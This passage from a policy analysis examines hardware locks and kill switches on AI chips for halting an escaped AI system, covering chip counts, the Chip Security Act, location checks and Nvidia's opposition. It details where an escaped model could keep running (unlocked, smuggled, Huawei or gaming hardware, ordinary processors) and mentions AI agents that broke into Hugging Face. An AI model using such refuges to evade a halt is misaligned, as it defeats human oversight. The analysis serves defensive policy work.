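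Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled during 2025. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If the stock also grows by that factor in 2026, it will reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of the year. The figures in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) suggest a somewhat higher total. In July, more than 60 very large data centres, some still under construction, represented about 12 million H100-equivalents, or 27% of the world's deployed computing power, which implies a total of about 44 million by the summer.

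Fifty million is ten times the 5 million chips in the earlier examples. Newer chips have about as much memory per H100-equivalent as the H100 does, so a halt that missed 1% would leave room for roughly ten times as many copies of a model as in those examples. Even that may be too low, because new chips have improved faster at running models than at arithmetic. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold while its arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

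A few companies make nearly all of these chips. Nvidia shipped about 66% of the computing power counted in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* for the last quarter of 2025. Google supplied 22%, AMD and Amazon 5% each, and Huawei 3%. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own over 70% of the existing stock. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

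### How quickly locked chips would take over

Suppose that every chip sold after a certain date has a lock, that nobody retires an old chip, and that the stock doubles every 10 months. After two years the stock is 2^(24/10) = 5.3 times its original size. The unlocked chips, which were once the whole stock, are 1/5.3 of it, or 19%. After three years they are 8%.

If some manufacturers don't take part, let p be the share of new computing power that has locks and G the number of times the stock has multiplied. The unlocked share is then:

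(1 − p) + p/G

The table uses the manufacturers' shares from the last quarter of 2025 and assumes that they stay the same.

| Who fits locks | Growth of the stock | Unlocked after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Eventual minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Doubles every 10 months | 44% | 19% | 8% | 0% |
| Everyone | 2.5 times a year | 40% | 16% | 6% | 0% |
| Everyone except Huawei | 2.5 times a year | 42% | 18% | 9% | 3% |
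| Only Nvidia | 2.5 times a year | 61% | 45% | 39% | 34% |

Huawei's absence would barely change these percentages, but Google's would change them a lot. Nvidia can't solve the problem alone, even though it is by far the largest seller.

If the stock of chips grew more slowly, unlocked chips would stay important for longer. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, though they aren't statistically significant. If the stock doubled only every two years, 35% of it would still be unlocked after three years, even if every manufacturer took part.

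The percentages are also misleading because the unlocked share of computing power can fall without the amount falling, and the amount matters more when an escaped system is looking for somewhere to run. If every chipmaker fits locks, the amount of unlocked computing power stays constant until owners retire their chips, but if only Nvidia does, it grows sixfold in three years.

Waiting for owners to retire their unlocked chips won't help much at first. Epoch AI thinks that chips probably last three to six years, and most of the world's chips are new. In a stock that grows 2.5-fold each year, 60% of the computing power is less than a year old. If every chip lasted exactly five years, 84% of the unlocked computing power would still be working three years after the last unlocked chip was sold, and 60% after four years. The rest would stop working during the fifth year. In practice, some owners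 would keep their chips longer, especially if the lack of a lock made them valuable.

The starting date therefore matters a lot. If locks had begun with the chips sold in January 2027, they would have left about 50 million H100-equivalents unlocked. At the current rate of growth, waiting until the end of 2027, when a firmware lock might be ready, would leave 125 million. Waiting another year for the first hardened chips would leave over 300 million. A weak lock that holds for some years could be worth more than a strong one that arrives later.

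### What the unlocked chips could run

**Older data-centre chips** are the largest group. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million of the next generation, Blackwell, outside China. Together, these are equivalent to about 11.5 million H100s. The older 4 million have enough memory for at least 570,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, if each copy uses seven chips. Many are already in large clusters, so they could also train new models.

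**Chips designed by cloud companies** are the next largest group. Google's TPUs provided almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and its supplier Broadcom shipped another 2 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Google trains and runs its largest models on TPUs, so in an emergency they can do anything an Nvidia chip can do. They should be among the easiest chips to lock, because Google controls their design and keeps most of them in its own data centres. The second advantage is shrinking, because Google has started to sell TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic.

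**Smuggled chips** are a smaller group whose owners would be especially unlikely to accept a lock. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That was about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's. The study made one estimate from indictments and news reports about chips that had left legal supply chains, and another from the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals. The two medians, 530,000 and 700,000, are reasonably close for a hidden trade. The largest uncertainty is how much smuggling went undetected.

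This is about 466,000 physical chips, enough for more than 66,000 copies of the trillion-parameter model. They may be spread among many buyers, which would make them less useful for training but harder to find. Locks on new chips would at least reduce future smuggling.

**Chinese accelerators** would probably stay outside any American system. By the end of March 2026, Huawei had sold about 907,000 Ascend 910C chips, equal to roughly 690,000 H100-equivalents, and 600,000 of the weaker 910B. For scale, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated that Huawei could have filled one of China's largest AI data centres with about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs, or 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 36,000 to 141,000). They based this on the chips Huawei would have had available and the site's electrical capacity, which they estimated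 from the rooftop cooling equipment visible in satellite images.

A site that matters little in the race to build the best AI can still be more than large enough to host an escaped one. Horinger has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, and less than 0.2% of the world's capacity, but it could hold about 21,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, assuming five 128 GB chips per copy.

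China's other sites add to this. *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center* (James, 2026) describes a report that the Chinese developer Z.ai has finished a 1-gigawatt site that uses only Chinese chips and has switched part of it on. Horinger's working buildings have about 170 megawatts for computing, so a full gigawatt of similar equipment would provide nearly half a million H100-equivalents. Cottier and Bye found only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, so most of the Z.ai site probably wasn't running yet.

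For now, the gap left by Huawei's chips, which have no lock, is mostly inside China. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that the company has shelved its plans to sell them abroad because it can't meet Chinese demand. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Huawei's total output of computing power is roughly one twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. The main limit is a shortage of fast memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China could supply in 2028, Epoch AI thinks it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output. But if American chips had locks and Huawei's didn't, foreign buyers would have a new reason to want Huawei's chips, and the company would have a new reason to export them.

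**Gaming GPUs** aren't included in Epoch AI's totals, so their total capacity is harder to estimate. A card with 32 GB of memory can hold a model of about 60 billion parameters at 4 bits each. If the world had 10 million such cards, they could hold 625,000 copies of a trillion-parameter model, but only if they were in groups of sixteen with decent connections between them, and most are in separate homes. Gaming GPUs are a more realistic refuge for small models, or for a large model's less demanding helpers.

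**Ordinary processors** are everywhere, but they run large models slowly, mainly because they can't read the weights quickly. Eight H100s can read about 27 terabytes a second from memory, while a good server processor reads about 0.6. At a forty-fifth of the speed, the work that took OpenAI's agents 13 hours inside Hugging Face would take 24 days, if model speed was the limiting factor. Nobody could lock these processors without endangering everything else that depends on computers, so a few slow copies might survive any halt.

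### Updating the chips people already own

Petrie's thousands of embedded circuits can't be added to a finished chip. A lock for existing chips has to be installed through firmware, so it would have the weaknesses of firmware locks, and each manufacturer would have to write its own. If the five large American owners updated all their chips, at most 30% of the world's computing power, or about 15 million H100-equivalents, would remain unlocked.

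If an owner ignores the update, the chip carries on as before, and neither rollback protection nor a withheld licence can change that. That leaves pressure from outside the chip:

- A government could fine owners who hadn't updated, and check by asking each chip for a signed report of its firmware version.
- Manufacturers could refuse to repair unlocked chips or sell their owners new ones. This would work well on cloud companies, which always want more chips, and badly on a smuggler's customers.
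- Nvidia could stop supporting old firmware in new versions of its driver and CUDA. Owners would eventually need the new software to run the latest models, but someone who only wanted to keep an existing model running could use the old software for the rest of the chip's life.

The owners who held out would probably include the people a halt is most likely to be needed against.

A cooperative owner can still switch off a chip that has no lock, perhaps sooner than the licence on a locked chip would expire. For the big American companies, a tested phone number and a legal duty to answer it might achieve much of what a firmware lock would, unless the AI system had already taken over the company's controls.

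### Finding, buying or gathering the rest

With registration, the authorities know whom to call and where to send an inspector. New chips would be easiest to register because so few companies make them. For old chips, someone would have to compare sales records with what is actually on site.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to Bloomberg reporting cited by Epoch AI. A count like this can show that about 50,000 chips are missing, but not where they are.

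Buying chips back is simple but expensive. Huang's figures imply an average price of about $25,000 for a chip of the H100's generation. Buying 4 million chips at half that price would cost $50 billion and remove only about 8% of the current stock. That is more than the rough estimate of what it would cost to stop every accelerator in the world for three days. A buy-back might also raise the price of unlocked chips and encourage owners to wait for a better offer. It makes more sense as a trade-in for small owners after the large owners have installed the firmware. Small owners would hand over old chips for a discount on locked ones.

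Chips without locks could be moved into supervised data centres, where supervisors can cut the power. The number of sites is manageable. The 60-odd sites in Liang's article account for about a quarter of the world's computing power, and 50 million H100-equivalents would fit in about 620 sites the size of Horinger. Moving chips out of thousands of smaller sites would be slow and unpopular, particularly with universities and companies that have good reasons to keep them nearby.

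Supervisors would also need to know what the chips were doing. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) proposes installing narrow-purpose checking equipment in data centres, and running checks in a shared data centre that both sides have verified and that would not expose private data. This would avoid waiting for a new generation of chips, and rival countries might trust equipment they had built together more than a lock designed by one of them. But it would only help supervisors decide which chips to stop, and they would still need a way to stop them.

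### MIRI's proposed agreement

MIRI, which wants no one to build superintelligence until it can be done safely, has published the most detailed plan for controlling existing chips. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that a coalition led by the United States and China gather AI chips into declared data centres and track new ones through the few companies that make them. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to move into a monitored facility.

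Inside those facilities, a developer planning a training run above a certain size would first have to report its code, data and expected number of calculations. According to MIRI's summary, American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run. A joint technical body would then monitor it and could pause it.

A common objection is that countries outside the agreement would carry on. MIRI replies that a coalition could still succeed if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Chip sales data partly support this. The United States and China together account for about 82% of the computing power sold since 2022. The remaining 18% would be about 9 million H100-equivalents, mostly on American chips whose owners depend on American or Taiwanese companies for more.

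The limit of 16 H100s suits MIRI's purpose because a training run of 5 × 10^26 calculations, about the size of the largest known in 2025, would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at half their rated speed. The obvious way around the rule is to connect many small clusters over the internet. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) covers how to detect that.

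The same limit would do little to contain a model that already exists. Sixteen H100s in an unmonitored building can run two copies of a trillion-parameter model. An agreement designed for containment would need a limit of six 80 GB chips or fewer, which would put even a single ordinary AI server under international supervision. That seems too intrusive for any government to accept in normal times. Under MIRI's plan, inspectors would still miss the last copies, but an emergency halt would be much easier to carry out because they would already be in the buildings with most of the chips.

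### How large a gap each halt can tolerate

Stopping a model that runs only in one company's data centres requires locks on the chips there or someone who can cut their power. Millions of unlocked chips elsewhere don't matter if the model hasn't copied itself.

A halt to large training runs can also work with many chips still unlocked, provided they are scattered. Finishing the run of 5 × 10^26 calculations within a year would take about 32,000 H100s at half speed, while 1,000 would need more than 30 years. But the halt would fail if even one large site were missed. In theory, Horinger could complete the run in less than five months, although its real speed would probably be lower. As training methods improve, smaller clusters will become dangerous, so the limit would have to fall over time.

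The hardest case to judge is a system that has spread but still gets most of its computing power from large data centres. Suppose it is using 500,000 H100-equivalents, 1% of the world's stock, and the aim is to cut that to 5,000. If 15 million unlocked H100-equivalents remain, the system can prevent this by capturing just over one in 3,000 of them, compared with one in 200 if 1 million remain. Reducing the number of unlocked chips therefore makes the system's task harder, but so does securing them better, which may be cheaper than trying to replace them all.

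A halt meant to eliminate every copy fails if any usable gap remains, and no combination of updates, registers and treaties will find the last few unlocked chips among tens of millions.

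## Chip tracking laws and China's objection

Locks can spread worldwide only if foreign buyers and their governments accept chips that have them. China objected in July 2025, before anyone had built such a lock. After American lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether its chips had backdoors, meaning hidden ways for outsiders to get in.

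### What the Chip Security Act would require

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced AI chips before they are exported or transferred abroad. Companies with export licences would have to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill on 8 May 2025, and Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced a House version the same month.

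The bill does not cover chips that stay in the United States, and those chips provide most of the world's AI computing power. A lock developed from the bill would therefore miss most of the chips an American model might be running on when it escaped.

The provision of the bill closest to remote disablement would require Commerce to study further mechanisms within a year, including ways to verify what work a chip is doing and "methods to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. Switching off a smuggled chip would be one such method. The study would also have to cover the cost of each method and any new vulnerabilities it might create. If Commerce judged a mechanism appropriate, it would have to require that mechanism on exported chips within another two years. As introduced, the bill could have led to a shutdown requirement within three years of enactment without another vote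 in Congress.

Lawmakers soon tried to rule out that reading. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an amendment dated 15 July, states that nothing in the act directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, such as a kill switch. The clause also mentions geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area. Companies could comply without a signal from the chip, for example through audits at the customer's site. Commerce could waive the law's requirements if competition from foreign chips undermined them, after trying another export rule.

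The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version on 26 March 2026 by a vote of 42–0, according to Bill Huizenga's office (*UNANIMOUS*). A week earlier, prosecutors had indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that the case had given the bill new urgency.

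The committee's text gives Commerce a year instead of 180 days. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects to this delay and to the wording on audits, which requires them to be "periodic" but not unannounced. An owner who knows when an audit is coming can hide evidence of violations beforehand.

By December 2026, the bill was close to passing as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the defence bill. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes an advocate who put the chance that at least a couple of the pending chip measures would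 pass at up to 65%. Congress was expected to publish the text within days. The final wording will determine whether the clause on kill switches stays in, which matters for a future halt.

### Finding a chip from signal delay

Suppose that a server in Singapore times a chip's reply to a challenge. Light covers 300 km in a millisecond, and the message has to travel both ways, so:

greatest possible distance in km = 150 × delay in milliseconds

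A reply within 4 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 600 km of the server that contacted it, because no signal travels faster than light. Beijing is about 4,500 km from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing would need at least 30 milliseconds to reply to a server in Singapore. In practice it would need at least 45, because signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum.

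An owner can add delay but can't remove it, so a smuggled chip can appear farther from the server than it is, but not nearer. A slow network can also make a lawful chip look suspicious, since each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the possible distance. Using several servers narrows down the chip's possible location, because it must be within range of all of them.

Center for AI Safety's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by an American non-profit, puts the accuracy of location verification at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, the Georgetown centre, of about 20 miles at best. Either is accurate enough to distinguish Singapore from Beijing, but not to reliably distinguish Hong Kong from Shenzhen, just across the border. A circle with a radius of 50 miles covers about 20,000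 square kilometres and could contain dozens of data centres, so an authorizer couldn't use this method to identify which building to halt.

The most direct way to cheat a location check is to steal the secret key the chip uses to sign its replies and put it on a computer in Singapore, which then answers for the chip. Key-extraction attacks like TEE.fail are therefore a bigger threat to these checks than networking tricks.

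The method's readiness for a legal mandate has been disputed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said of course the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster said they never put that in writing.

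Nvidia has since made the question less important. On 30 November 2026 it announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips would have to use Fleet Intelligence, the location-checking software it had introduced as optional a year earlier. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the software monitors more than 100,000 GPUs. By October 2025 Nvidia had shipped 7 million chips from the H100's generation and the one after it, so the monitored GPUs equal less than 2% of that total.

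### Whether a location check could disable a chip

The Center for AI Safety argues that chip-tracking software would measure a delay and report the result, but would have no means of slowing the chip or reading its data. A chip moved to another country would keep working as before. The owner would control the software, which would use the channel Nvidia's chips already use to prove what software they are running.

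This is right about the software the center describes, but it explains why such software is weak against smugglers. A smuggler who controls the software can leave it out. The missing reply might help investigators identify the customer who resold the chip, and Nvidia could stop supplying that customer, but the chip would keep running. Only a check that the chip had to pass to keep working, like the one in *The Closing Window*, would stop it. A government that wants tracking to do more against smuggling therefore has a reason to require such a check, and foreign buyers fear that it will.

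The legal protection against kill switches is weaker than the center claims. It says the act "explicitly forbids" them, but the clause it quotes provides only that the act may not be construed as requiring one. Commerce might still be able to demand a shutdown feature through its separate power over export licences, as Petrie suggested in 2024. Congress could also change the law, or Nvidia the firmware, after the chips had reached their buyers.

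Other critics worry about security. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that mandatory location checks could compromise systems that use the chips, including those of American allies. The Center for AI Safety replies that the check needs only a software update. That should keep the risk small, though a flaw in the update could still let an attacker into the server. An attacker who broke only the location check could fake or leak a chip's location, which is much less serious than stopping the chip.

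A better-founded objection concerns who gets the data. The center says companies would keep the data unless they had a problem to report. But both the original bill and the July 2025 draft would let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every exported chip they cover. A foreign government could reasonably object to an American register of its data centres even if nobody could switch them off.

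Trade associations add that tracking would make American chips less competitive. The center thinks it would make them more competitive, because without tracking Washington must either block exports to risky regions or tolerate smuggling, which the center estimates at 140,000 chips in 2024. Its argument is plausible for allies who want more chips than Washington now allows them, but much less plausible for China, since the tracking is meant to keep chips out of China.

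### The summons of 31 July 2025

Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker variant of the H100, to comply with American limits on exports to China. The Trump administration blocked sales of the chip in April 2025 and allowed them again in mid-July. On 21 July, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might build backdoors into chips and use special signals to control devices remotely. Two days later, the White House's AI Action Plan recommended exploring location verification for advanced chips.

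The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) summoned Nvidia on 31 July. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator said that serious security problems in Nvidia's chips had recently come to light. It said that American lawmakers wanted exported chips to have tracking functions, and that American AI experts had revealed that the technologies for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely were "mature". The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risks from vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting material.

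The CAC cited three laws, on cybersecurity, data security and personal information. Geopolitechs identifies an article in each that lets officials summon a company when they find a significant risk. A summons is not normally a penalty, and the company fines that might have followed, up to 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), were trivial for Nvidia.

When the CAC summoned Nvidia, it had not opened a formal cybersecurity review of the company, which would have been much more serious. The CAC announced such a review of the American memory maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and ruled on 21 May that Micron had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's chips, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

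Nvidia denied that its chips have backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025). In August, it then argued publicly against kill switches.

### Where the claim about remote shutdown came from

The CAC did not name its experts or publish any technical evidence. *“Sophisticated” backdoors* (2025), from the German technology site heise online, reported that there was no known confirmation that the technology was mature. Some coverage made the allegation sound more specific than it was. Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025), for example, reported that the CAC said tracking and shutdown technologies were built into the H20. In the translated statement, the CAC said only that the technologies were mature, which could be true even if Nvidia had never put them in a chip.

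The most likely source is an interview that Foster, a former particle physicist, gave to Reuters in early May 2025. Foster said the technology to track chips was readily available and much of it was already in Nvidia's products, and independent experts whom Reuters consulted agreed. Foster also wanted rules to prevent chips without a proper export licence from starting up, but said this was technically harder. If the CAC relied on that report, it applied what the experts had said about tracking to shutdown as well.

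Research papers on chip locks are another possible source for the CAC's word "mature". CNAS and Petrie had both written that much of the necessary technology already existed, but they were describing a lock that Nvidia would still have to build. Nobody has confirmed which source the CAC used.

| Claim in the summer of 2025 | What public evidence shows by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American lawmakers want to track exported chips | True, and their bill is close to passing |
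| Technology to track Nvidia's chips is mature | Largely borne out, since Nvidia announced location software in December 2025, though customers have to install it |
| Technology to shut the chips down remotely is mature | Unsupported. Signed firmware could be part of a lock, but Ansari found no working prototype of remote disablement in April 2026 |
| The H20 has a backdoor | No public evidence, and Nvidia denies it |

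The H20 could have a backdoor despite the lack of public evidence. Outsiders can't fully inspect its firmware, and a spy agency that had found a backdoor might keep the details secret. But the CAC's statement gives no reason to suspect the H20 more than any other chip whose manufacturer can sign new firmware.

### What happened to Nvidia's sales

Chinese officials soon began to discourage purchases. Bloomberg reported on 12 August 2025 that they had urged companies to avoid the H20, particularly for government work. Later that month, Nvidia asked suppliers to pause H20 production. In September, the CAC told large internet companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, according to the Financial Times. In November, Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with state funding should use only Chinese AI chips.

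The security dispute probably contributed, since the CAC was involved in both July and September, but trade policy explains more. The Financial Times linked the September order to Chinese officials' judgement that domestic chips had caught up with the ones Washington allowed Nvidia to sell. That month, Chinese regulators also made a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken competition law, in a case about its 2020 purchase of the networking company Mellanox. They had opened the case in December 2024, five months before Cotton introduced the tracking bill.

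The H200 is the best evidence that fear of a kill switch wasn't decisive. It is more powerful than the H20 but belongs to the same generation, so any hidden shutdown feature in one would probably be in the other. In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 exports to China case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported in August that Beijing had approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent. Washington had licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland. Beijing would be unlikely to have let two of its most important technology companies install these chips if it had been convinced that Washington could switch them off.

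Beijing still kept H200 imports low. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. It attributes the limits to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology. On 17 November, Nvidia said, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping licensed chips of this generation to China, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the previous quarter.

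Faisal reports that one of the bills attached to the US defence package would close the market further by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. When senators moved to include the chip bills in July, Beijing objected that they threatened global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

James found in August that domestic chips already dominated the Chinese market, even though Huawei can't meet demand. An emergency halt that covered China would therefore increasingly need locks that Chinese companies designed and Beijing was willing to use, and a better lock from Nvidia would make little difference there.

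### What another state would need to see

In 2025 China objected to a shutdown feature that nobody had shown to exist. If chips did have an emergency lock, the objection would be correct, and the manufacturer could not answer it by denying that the feature exists. The dispute gives some clues about what would satisfy Beijing or any other government, though this is a matter of judgement.

A government would need to be able to examine the lock. The CAC asked Nvidia for proof about a chip whose firmware is secret, but no document could have provided that proof. The buyer's engineers could inspect a random sample of chips, as Petrie proposed. If the design were published, they could also compile the firmware themselves and check that the chip runs exactly that version. The manufacturer could still add a feature in a later update, so the buyer's government would need time to examine each update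 before its data centres installed it.

Inspecting an open design would only confirm that whoever held the keys could stop the chips, so a state would also want a veto, such as a rule that either state's signature is enough to renew a licence. Either government could then block a halt, but a state whose own data centres were running an escaped system would have strong reasons to agree to one. A lock without the veto might leave a larger gap, because the state would probably not allow the chips in at all.

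The rules for remote locks would have to apply in the United States too. The Chip Security Act covers only exports, and a lock limited in the same way would look like a weapon against foreign buyers, whatever its designers intended. Putting the lock on American chips first would make the system more useful and give other governments a reason to believe that it was for emergencies.

For the same reason, an emergency lock should be separate from export control. The US government has changed its policy on H20 and H200 sales to China several times since April 2025. If the key for stopping an escaped AI system can also be used to punish a customer in a trade dispute, foreign buyers will assume that somebody will eventually use it that way. This is awkward for supporters of chip locks, because the US government has been most willing to consider the locks as a tool for export control.

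Buyers might also demand licences long enough to outlast a diplomatic crisis, but these would slow a halt. If licences lasted 90 days and their renewal dates were evenly spread, only one chip in 180 would stop in the first 12 hours. A veto would protect buyers better without slowing the halt, since their own government could keep renewing the licences.

Smaller countries might accept a lock with fewer safeguards because they now have few other places to buy advanced chips. If Huawei starts exporting many chips, they could buy those instead, though they would have to ask the same questions about Beijing.

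## Nvidia's refusal to build kill switches

On 5 August 2025, five days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the company published a post in which its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its GPUs "do not and should not" have kill switches or backdoors. "Do not" was directed at Beijing, which suspected that Washington could already control the chips, and "should not" at Washington, where Representative Bill Foster wanted to keep chips from starting up if they reached the wrong buyers. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Slams Backdoor In Scathing Dismissal Of AI Chip Kill Switches* also noted that the post addressed both audiences.

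Nvidia could not easily give the US and Chinese governments different answers. If Reber had told US officials that engineers could build a safe lock, Chinese officials would have had another reason to distrust the chips. The post is therefore better evidence of Nvidia's position than of what is technically possible.

Nvidia also had money at stake. A lock required only on American exports would burden Nvidia most, as the largest exporter, and an emergency halt would idle the chips it sells. The Straits Times' *Nvidia unveils safety product after rogue AI incidents* (2026) points out that the company's fortunes depend on the AI boom continuing at full speed. This financial interest doesn't make Reber's arguments wrong, but each one needs to be checked separately.

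### Reber's arguments

Reber's main technical claim is that hard-coded, single-point controls are always a bad idea. If one mechanism can shut down a whole system, anyone who captures that mechanism can shut it down too, so on this view a kill switch would help hackers. Reber instead recommends "defense in depth", which means layering several safeguards so that one flaw can't bring everything down.

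Reber compares this with Spectre and Meltdown, two processor flaws disclosed in 2018 that let programs read data they should not have been able to access. Governments and companies worked together to get rid of them. Reber adds that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, not create them. But Spectre and Meltdown were accidents useful only to attackers, while a lock would have a purpose. The disagreement is over whether that purpose justifies the risk.

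The post lists systems that use GPUs, including medical scanners, DNA sequencers, air-traffic radar, city traffic systems, casino machines and game consoles. The list is a good argument against a law that covers every GPU, but a weaker one against a lock on data-centre accelerators alone.

Reber also cites the Clipper chip, the encryption chip with government access that failed in the 1990s, as a warning about built-in controls.

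Supporters of a kill switch sometimes compare it to the features that find or wipe a lost phone. Reber replies that those features are optional and controlled by the phone's user, whereas a GPU kill switch would be more like a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Some American car lenders do something similar with devices that stop a car from starting when the borrower misses payments. These devices work, though borrowers understandably dislike them.

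Reber's last argument, for which he gives no figures, is that a mandate would damage trust in American technology and thereby harm the country's economy and national security. China's summons shows that the distrust is real, but Chinese purchases since then have depended more on trade policy, so it is hard to say how many sales Nvidia would lose if its chips had an actual kill switch.

### Which locks the arguments apply to

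Much of the post is about secrecy. Reber describes controls that could disable GPUs without the user's knowledge and consent, and writes that no secret backdoor is a good one. But CNAS, RAND and Petrie all proposed locks that buyers would know about, such as one that requires the owner to request a new operating licence every day.

| Reber's argument | Secret backdoor | Disclosed lock, one key holder | Disclosed lock, several key holders |
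|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers would exploit it | Applies fully, and outsiders can't look for flaws | Applies, but outsiders can examine the design | Applies to flaws in the lock, less to stolen keys |
| It is a single point of failure | Applies | Applies | Applies if all the holders use the same equipment or software |
| GPUs run vital services | Applies, and nobody can prepare for a shutdown | Depends on which chips the law covers | Depends on which chips the law covers |
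| The user doesn't control it | Applies | Applies | Applies |
| It would damage trust in American technology | Applies once someone discovers it | Applies, especially abroad | Weaker if the buyer's government can keep its chips running |

The Clipper chip doesn't fit the argument about secrecy, because the US government announced it publicly. The government also split the key needed for access between two agencies, so the chip is closer to a disclosed lock with several key holders. But both agencies belonged to the same government, which gave foreign buyers little protection. Splitting the key also didn't prevent a flaw in the chip itself.

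Reber's objection to hard-coding applies mainly to Petrie's 2025 design, which builds the authorizer's public key into the circuit. A manufacturer could repair or remove a firmware lock with an update, but not a lock built into the circuit. For an emergency halt, this is both a drawback and an advantage, because an attacker who can't change the circuit can't remove the lock either.

The objection about user control applies to every version, because a stop that the owner can override is useless when the owner refuses to act or has lost control of the servers. The real disagreement is over whether such emergencies are likely enough to justify a lock, which Reber doesn't discuss. His post appeared when most of the debate was about smuggled chips, almost a year before the Hugging Face break-in.

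### The wider opposition

Others had made the commercial argument earlier. In March 2024 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published Castro's reply to the RAND and CNAS proposals, *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject “Kill Switches” For AI*. Castro argued that the locks could impose considerable costs on American chipmakers, make their products less competitive and raise the price of computing worldwide, and that customers would get nothing in return. Castro added that lost sales would leave American companies with less money for research and their foreign competitors with more.

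Castro illustrates offline licensing with a hypothetical Indian company that buys 10,000 Nvidia GPUs and later passes them to a Chinese firm. Nvidia or the US government could make the chips useless by refusing further licences. But they could do the same to an Indian company that had kept its chips and broken no rules. Castro thinks even close allies might find that hard to accept.

Castro points out that American officials worry China could remotely disable connected cars and port cranes in the United States. If Washington considers that intolerable, it can't expect other governments to accept an American switch on their data centres. This seems to be Castro's best argument, and publishing the lock's design wouldn't answer it.

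Castro was less hostile to RAND's other proposal, "fixed set", calling it a much narrower and far less controversial intervention. It would let a chip communicate only with approved chips, or only below a certain speed, so that nobody could combine many small exported devices into a supercomputer. Fixed set would do little to stop an escaped model that fits on one server.

Some of the other objections concern only export control. Castro, for example, doubted that restrictions would hold back China, which already had a stock of chips and was developing its own, but an emergency halt doesn't depend on holding China back.

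### What the proposers of chip controls can reply

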